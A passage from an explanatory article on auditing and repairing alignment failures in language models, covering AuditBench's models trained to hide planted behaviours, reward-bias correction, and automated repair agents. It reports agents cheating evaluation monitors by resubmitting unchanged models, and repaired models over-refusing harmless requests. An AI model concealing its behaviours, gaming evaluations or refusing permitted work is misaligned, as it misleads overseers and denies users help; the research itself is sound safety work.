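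AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent that can start fresh on each run. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

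| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

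In text completion, the model continues a passage outside the chat format, where training to conceal the behaviour may have less influence. The helper improved the results by trying many different prompts. On its own, the agent did not use text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

Some tools produced misleading evidence. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other cases, the agent misread good evidence. Petri's summaries clearly described a model that became more excited as a conversation went on, but the agent put this in a familiar category, sycophancy, instead of describing what the model did.

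For some behaviours, the main difficulty was knowing what to test. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, because it had no reason to mention an employer. When it had a model write the user's next message, the model invented users from Anthropic, which showed the agent what to test. With this tool and a helper, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

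Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, particularly for common faults such as flattery. A useful baseline would be an agent that made ten guesses without talking to the model. AuditBench also rewards the agent for identifying a behaviour, which is only the first step in diagnosis. An agent could correctly report that a model flatters users without knowing which part of the training caused it.

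Diff Mining comes closer to the question of what training changed. It gives ordinary web text to a model before and after fine-tuning, and for each possible next token it calculates:

difference = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

Kocher and colleagues repeat this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 passages. At every position they record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token appears. A model trained on cake recipes, for example, may give "cake" a slightly higher score even when the passage is about something else.

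On an open copy of Marks and colleagues' model, the most frequent tokens, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", related to about a third of the 52 false beliefs. Passages in Spanish and other languages revealed a belief about colour words that English text had not.

This figure isn't comparable with AuditBench's success rates. Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched them to the tokens, and a general word such as "math" could match a belief by accident. The tokens also don't reveal the beliefs themselves. For example, the token "JavaScript" corresponds to the belief that reward models dislike semicolons in JavaScript code, which nobody could infer from the name of the language. Running the same comparison on a model without these beliefs would show how many matches occur by chance. Still, the list could help an auditor decide where to start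 looking.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they planted the behaviours. They trained some models on 40,000 documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method to discourage confessions. Averaged over all the tools, the agent's success rate ranged from 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination (documents with the weaker method) to 22.2% on the hardest (conversations with the stronger method), where hardly any tool helped.

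Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest models. A benchmark of only such models would have made the tool look excellent. The models had learned from documents, so document completion may have brought the information out unusually well.

Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones because the training data that produces them is more concentrated. In AuditBench, half of the training conversations demonstrated the hidden behaviour, whereas many of the prompt groups in Bhalla and colleagues' real preference dataset were tiny. Concentrated training can leave an unusually clear trace in a model's activations. When Kocher and colleagues diluted their training data with up to twice as much ordinary text, Diff Mining still worked better than an earlier method, but the planted material always made up at least a third of the total.

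In another respect, planted faults can be harder to find than ordinary ones, because the model may be trained to deny them. The updated GPT-4o flattered users openly, but OpenAI missed the problem because its launch tests didn't measure sycophancy. AuditBench isn't designed to detect such gaps in a developer's tests. A developer could test its own process by planting a mild fault through a small share of realistic preference pairs, without training the model to hide it, and seeing whether its usual checks catch it.

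The fault in OLMo 2 is more realistic evidence because it arose by accident. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* found it without a target specified in advance, although people still had to decide which of the unusual behaviours were worrying. Testing the suspected cause required the original preference data and a version of the model from before it was trained on that data. Few developers release both, so the method's causal claims have been tested only on OLMo.

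## Repairing a failure and checking for new ones

Each possible cause of a failure calls for a different repair. The table continues the example of a model that praises bad business plans.

| Cause | Repair | Main cost | What a wrong diagnosis wastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading cue in the prompt | Change the system prompt, or train on pairs that vary the cue | Low for a new prompt | Little except time |
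| A contradictory specification | Rewrite the rules, or say which one takes priority | Staff time, then new labels and retraining | The labels collected under the new rule |
| Wrong labels | Relabel the pairs | Human judgements, then retraining the reward model and the policy | Reviewers' time spent confirming correct labels |
| A misgeneralising reward model | Add counterexamples, or edit the reward model | Low for an edit, higher for new pairs, plus retraining the policy | A training run, and perhaps a cue that the reward model was using well |
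| Over-optimisation | Retrain the policy with a stronger penalty, or stop earlier | A training run and some of its benefits | A less capable model that still flatters |
| Inheritance from pretraining | Switch to another base model, or add many more preference pairs | Usually the highest | The old model's training, in exchange for a base with leanings of its own |

A small trial can prevent much of this waste. Suppose a developer suspects that 5,000 pairs have wrong labels, and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Relabelling them all would take 250 hours, while checking a random sample of 200 would take 10. If the reviewers reverse only 6 of the 200 labels, the labels probably aren't the main cause of the failure. If they reverse 120, full relabelling is worth the money, and it may help as much as it did with LMArena's votes on unsafe requests.

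A developer who doesn't yet know the cause can have another model check each response before the user sees it, and block or rewrite the bad ones, as VIVALDI did with advice. The developer can do this immediately, but it adds cost and delay to every response and doesn't change the model that produces them. When failures are rare, the check may also block more good responses than bad ones, for the same reason that most of an LM judge's flags can be wrong.

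### When one bias replaces another

Correcting a reward model can go wrong even when the diagnosis is right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when a reward model relies on several cues and a developer suppresses one, training may push the policy towards another.

For this to happen, the cues must carry some information about quality, which makes them useful to the reward model. They must also be correlated, so that when one changes, another tends to change too.

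In an invented example, a model answers questions it is unsure about with a hedged answer of 60 words half the time and a blunt answer of 40 words the other half. The reward model gives 0.02 points per word and 0.4 points for bluntness, so both answers score 1.2. The developer then removes the reward for length. The blunt answer now leads by 0.4 points, and if β is 0.2, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a blunt answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. Blunt answers rise from 50% to 88% because the reward for length no longer offsets the reward for bluntness, which hasn't changed.

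The usual check would miss this. A common correction uses a fixed set of responses to estimate how many points the reward model gives for length, then subtracts them:

corrected reward = reward − (estimated points per word × number of words)

On that same set, the estimated reliance on length is now exactly zero, and the reliance on every other measured feature is unchanged. These estimates may not hold for the different responses the policy will write once it trains on the corrected reward.

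Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome by what happens to the true quality of the policy's responses and to the other biases:

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Substitution |

They prove that no score calculated on the fixed test set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the analyst knows the true quality of every response in the set. The proof changes only the reference policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same. Training then leads to a different outcome for each of four reference policies, although every test score is identical.

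### The evidence for substitution

To show the effect in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from its reward for each token it wrote. They did four training runs each with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
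| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed the same, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the damage. Sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

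It's less clear that the search for confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. The strong penalty was 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, so cutting 34 tokens raised the reward by 2.7 points, and the model may have lost accuracy by shortening its answers to gain that reward. The size of the penalty also wasn't based on an estimate of this reward model's bias, and Fein and colleagues had named the same reward model as one that already penalised long answers too much. Some of the damage may therefore be overcorrection. Asking the original model for equally short answers would show how much accuracy falls because of brevity alone.

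A link between length and sycophancy has more direct support. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the author's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophantic responses. When the models had to give a one-word verdict instead, the verdict was not reliably associated with length, so the link may depend on how the analyst asks for a judgment.

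The same researchers retested a published calibration that removes the correlation between reward and length across a whole dataset. It cut the average strength of that correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to compare responses to the same prompt, and averaging over prompts had hidden a problem there. Within prompts, three of the five reward models had a stronger length bias after calibration than before, in favor of shorter responses.

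They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the new tests. Twelve reported better responses from the policy but didn't check a full set of other biases. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the policy's true quality. Those corrections may have worked, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

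Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two reference policies from different model families. The analyst can train each policy briefly or use best-of-N selection, in which the policy generates N responses and the analyst keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The analyst should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. These results can rule out the correction having replaced one bias with another only if both biases were measured.

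### Corrections that appear to work

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models by deleting the direction in a model's activity that represents a bias. This linear correction passed some of these tests. They had the reward models choose among 64 responses to each of 512 prompts. Correcting for length reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, the chosen responses also won more comparisons that controlled for length. On school maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

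The side effects on ranking look small. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and didn't change after the correction for hedging. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant loss, but they allowed a drop of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard.

An analyst should set the strength of the correction separately for each reward model. For one model, the correlation between the level of confidence it preferred and whether its answer was correct rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with full correction, but fell to almost zero when the correction was 1.5 times as strong. For another model, full correction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. The best-of-N tests also didn't measure whether the length correction had made the chosen responses more confident or more sycophantic, so they can't rule out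 substitution.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) corrects several biases together by editing only the final weights of the reward model, which turn its internal activity into a score. The method identifies which patterns of activity go with attributes such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each attribute, it computes an edit that reduces the attribute's influence without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a set amount. Given a new dataset, it ranks the edits by how strongly the reward follows each attribute in that dataset and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the highest-ranked ones. This ranking needs responses but no preference labels.

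| Benchmark | Original accuracy | After retraining | After several edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The figures are averages over five reward models, and the retraining column gives the better of two retraining methods. The 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict is the largest, but random guessing would score 50% there. The edits stopped style from misleading the reward models on these pairs, but did not make the models good at judging them.

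Liu and colleagues also trained two policies on an edited reward model. Both wrote shorter responses than policies trained on the original, and a judge found less needless verbosity and sycophancy. The share of sycophantic responses fell from 11% to 3% for the Llama policy, with no change in quality, and from 8% to 4% for the Qwen policy, with a slight rise in quality.

This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because it comes from what the policies wrote. But the training used only one of the five reward models, and that model had gained the most from editing on two of the three benchmarks. A single language model judged the responses, and the comparison didn't include confidence, the bias that grew in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

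Retraining the reward model takes more work than editing it but can remove nonlinear biases. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict an attribute, such as the difference in length between two responses, from the reward model's internal activity. They then penalise the reward model to the extent that the network can predict the attribute. They report better results than earlier corrections for length, sycophancy and formatting. Like the edits, the method covers only attributes that the developer has named.

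### Letting AI agents search for repairs

Choosing and testing repairs takes a lot of researchers' time, and AI agents can now do some of the work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes a model to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised version dropped "reliably" from the title, which is now *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

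The study covered ten failures: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, power seeking, concealing uncertainty, complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), and obeying instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection). For each, Chen and colleagues picked a small open model that showed it. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and saw one another's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use test data, and another model read their code to enforce this.

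The measure of success was the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, which Chen and colleagues combined with a geometric mean so that a method couldn't score well by improving on only some of them. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives a score of 43%, while the ordinary average would be 63%. If any test shows no improvement, the overall score is zero.

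According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they made behaviour safer in nearly all the Petri audits.

To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, maths and instruction-following. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. Instruction-following fell for all ten selected methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but no single drop was large enough for rejection. If each result were equally likely to go up or down, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The ten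 results aren't fully independent, since they share questions and some share a model, but the most likely explanation is that the methods do weaken instruction-following. In the first release, Chen and colleagues wrote that the methods preserved general capability, and in the revised one they changed this to "largely" preserved.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

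Neither the paper nor Anthropic treats this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without being able to test and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and some of those scores will have been raised by luck. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap and the measurement had a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of them would appear to close about 60%.

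Anthropic's summary compares 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for people, but the agents' figure averages only the winning methods from several runs, while the human figure averages every proposal from six researchers. Comparing the best method from each side, Anthropic reports a 20% advantage for the agents. The study supports using agents to search for repairs cheaply, but it doesn't establish that they are better researchers than people.

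In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had spent 60 hours optimising for the Petri audit used to measure the 65%, so a new audit might show a larger difference between the repaired and released models.

The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could also contain subtler, systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and still look convincing. Using fixed tests to judge each repair reduces that risk, but only for failures the tests cover.

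### Testing the same cases before and after

An analyst should run the model on the same cases before and after a repair and count the changes in both directions. Suppose that of 1,000 cases, 60 that used to fail now pass, and 25 that used to pass now fail. The net gain is 35 cases, or 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 5.3. McNemar's test gives:

(60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) = 14.4

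A value this high would occur by chance only about once in 7,000 times, so the repair has probably reduced the overall failure rate. It could still have done serious harm. Suppose the repair trained the model not to give in to users, and the changes break down like this:

| Category | Cases | Fixed | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants praise for a bad plan | 300 | 38 | 2 |
| User disputes a correct answer | 250 | 20 | 1 |
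| User corrects a real mistake | 50 | 0 | 22 |
| Everything else | 400 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 25 newly broken cases, 22 are in the category where the user correctly points out a mistake, which makes up 5% of the test. If the breakages were spread evenly, only one or two would be in this category. The model has learned to resist users whether or not they are right, and it now rejects at least 44% of valid corrections. The developer should add training pairs in which the user is right and the better response admits the mistake, then run the whole test again.

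The analyst should also run the unrepaired model twice, because responses vary from run to run and some cases will change even without a repair. If about 20 cases change from pass to fail between the two runs, and about 20 from fail to pass, then 25 newly broken cases spread across the test would not be very concerning, but 22 in one small category would still need an explanation. Severity matters too, since one new answer that gives a dangerous dose could outweigh all 60 fixes.

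### Why the old cases aren't enough

Retesting only the cases that failed makes almost any repair look good. If a model fails certain cases half the time, and an analyst retests 100 of those failures, about 50 will pass without any repair. Retesting the cases that passed as well corrects for this, because some of them will fail the second time.

Developers also adjust a repair until it passes the tests they have. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this by giving one team of agents a single prompt injection test to optimise for. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. When agents optimised for a single jailbreak test, their best methods left average scores on the other tests almost unchanged.

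Some of those jailbreak methods improved their score by refusing more requests of every kind. On one test, the methods that failed a separate check for over-refusal had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Even a varied set of tests has limits: the top-ranked method's extra progress on the tests produced no measurable improvement in Petri's audit for deception. The untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 in the audit, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method reduced it to 5.7.

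New cases should therefore test for the same failure in unfamiliar settings and include situations where the opposite behaviour is right. For the business plan example, these would be bad plans in other industries and good plans that deserve praise. The analyst should write or collect these cases before seeing how the repaired model behaves, and keep them from whoever is adjusting the repair.

### What an error report should state

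A reader needs enough detail to judge whether the failure was real and whether the repair worked. The example below is invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard | The rule against flattery in the specification dated 1 September |
| Sampling | 400 plans drawn at random from requests for business advice, excluding uploaded files |
| Category definitions | "Flattery" means praising a plan that the model, asked separately, says will lose money |
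| Coder agreement | Two people coded the same 100 replies, with a kappa of 0.71 |
| Rates with intervals | 48 failures before the repair, or 12% (9–15%), and 20 after it, or 5% (3–7%) |
| Causal tests | Retraining with 600 corrected labels reduced flattery, while retraining without 600 random pairs did not |
| Side effects | The repair fixed 37 cases and broke 9, including 7 sound plans that the model now criticises |

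If a language model labelled the failures, the report should name the model and state how often its labels matched people's. It should also give the number of repairs the developer tried, because the best of 20 attempts will usually look better than it is.
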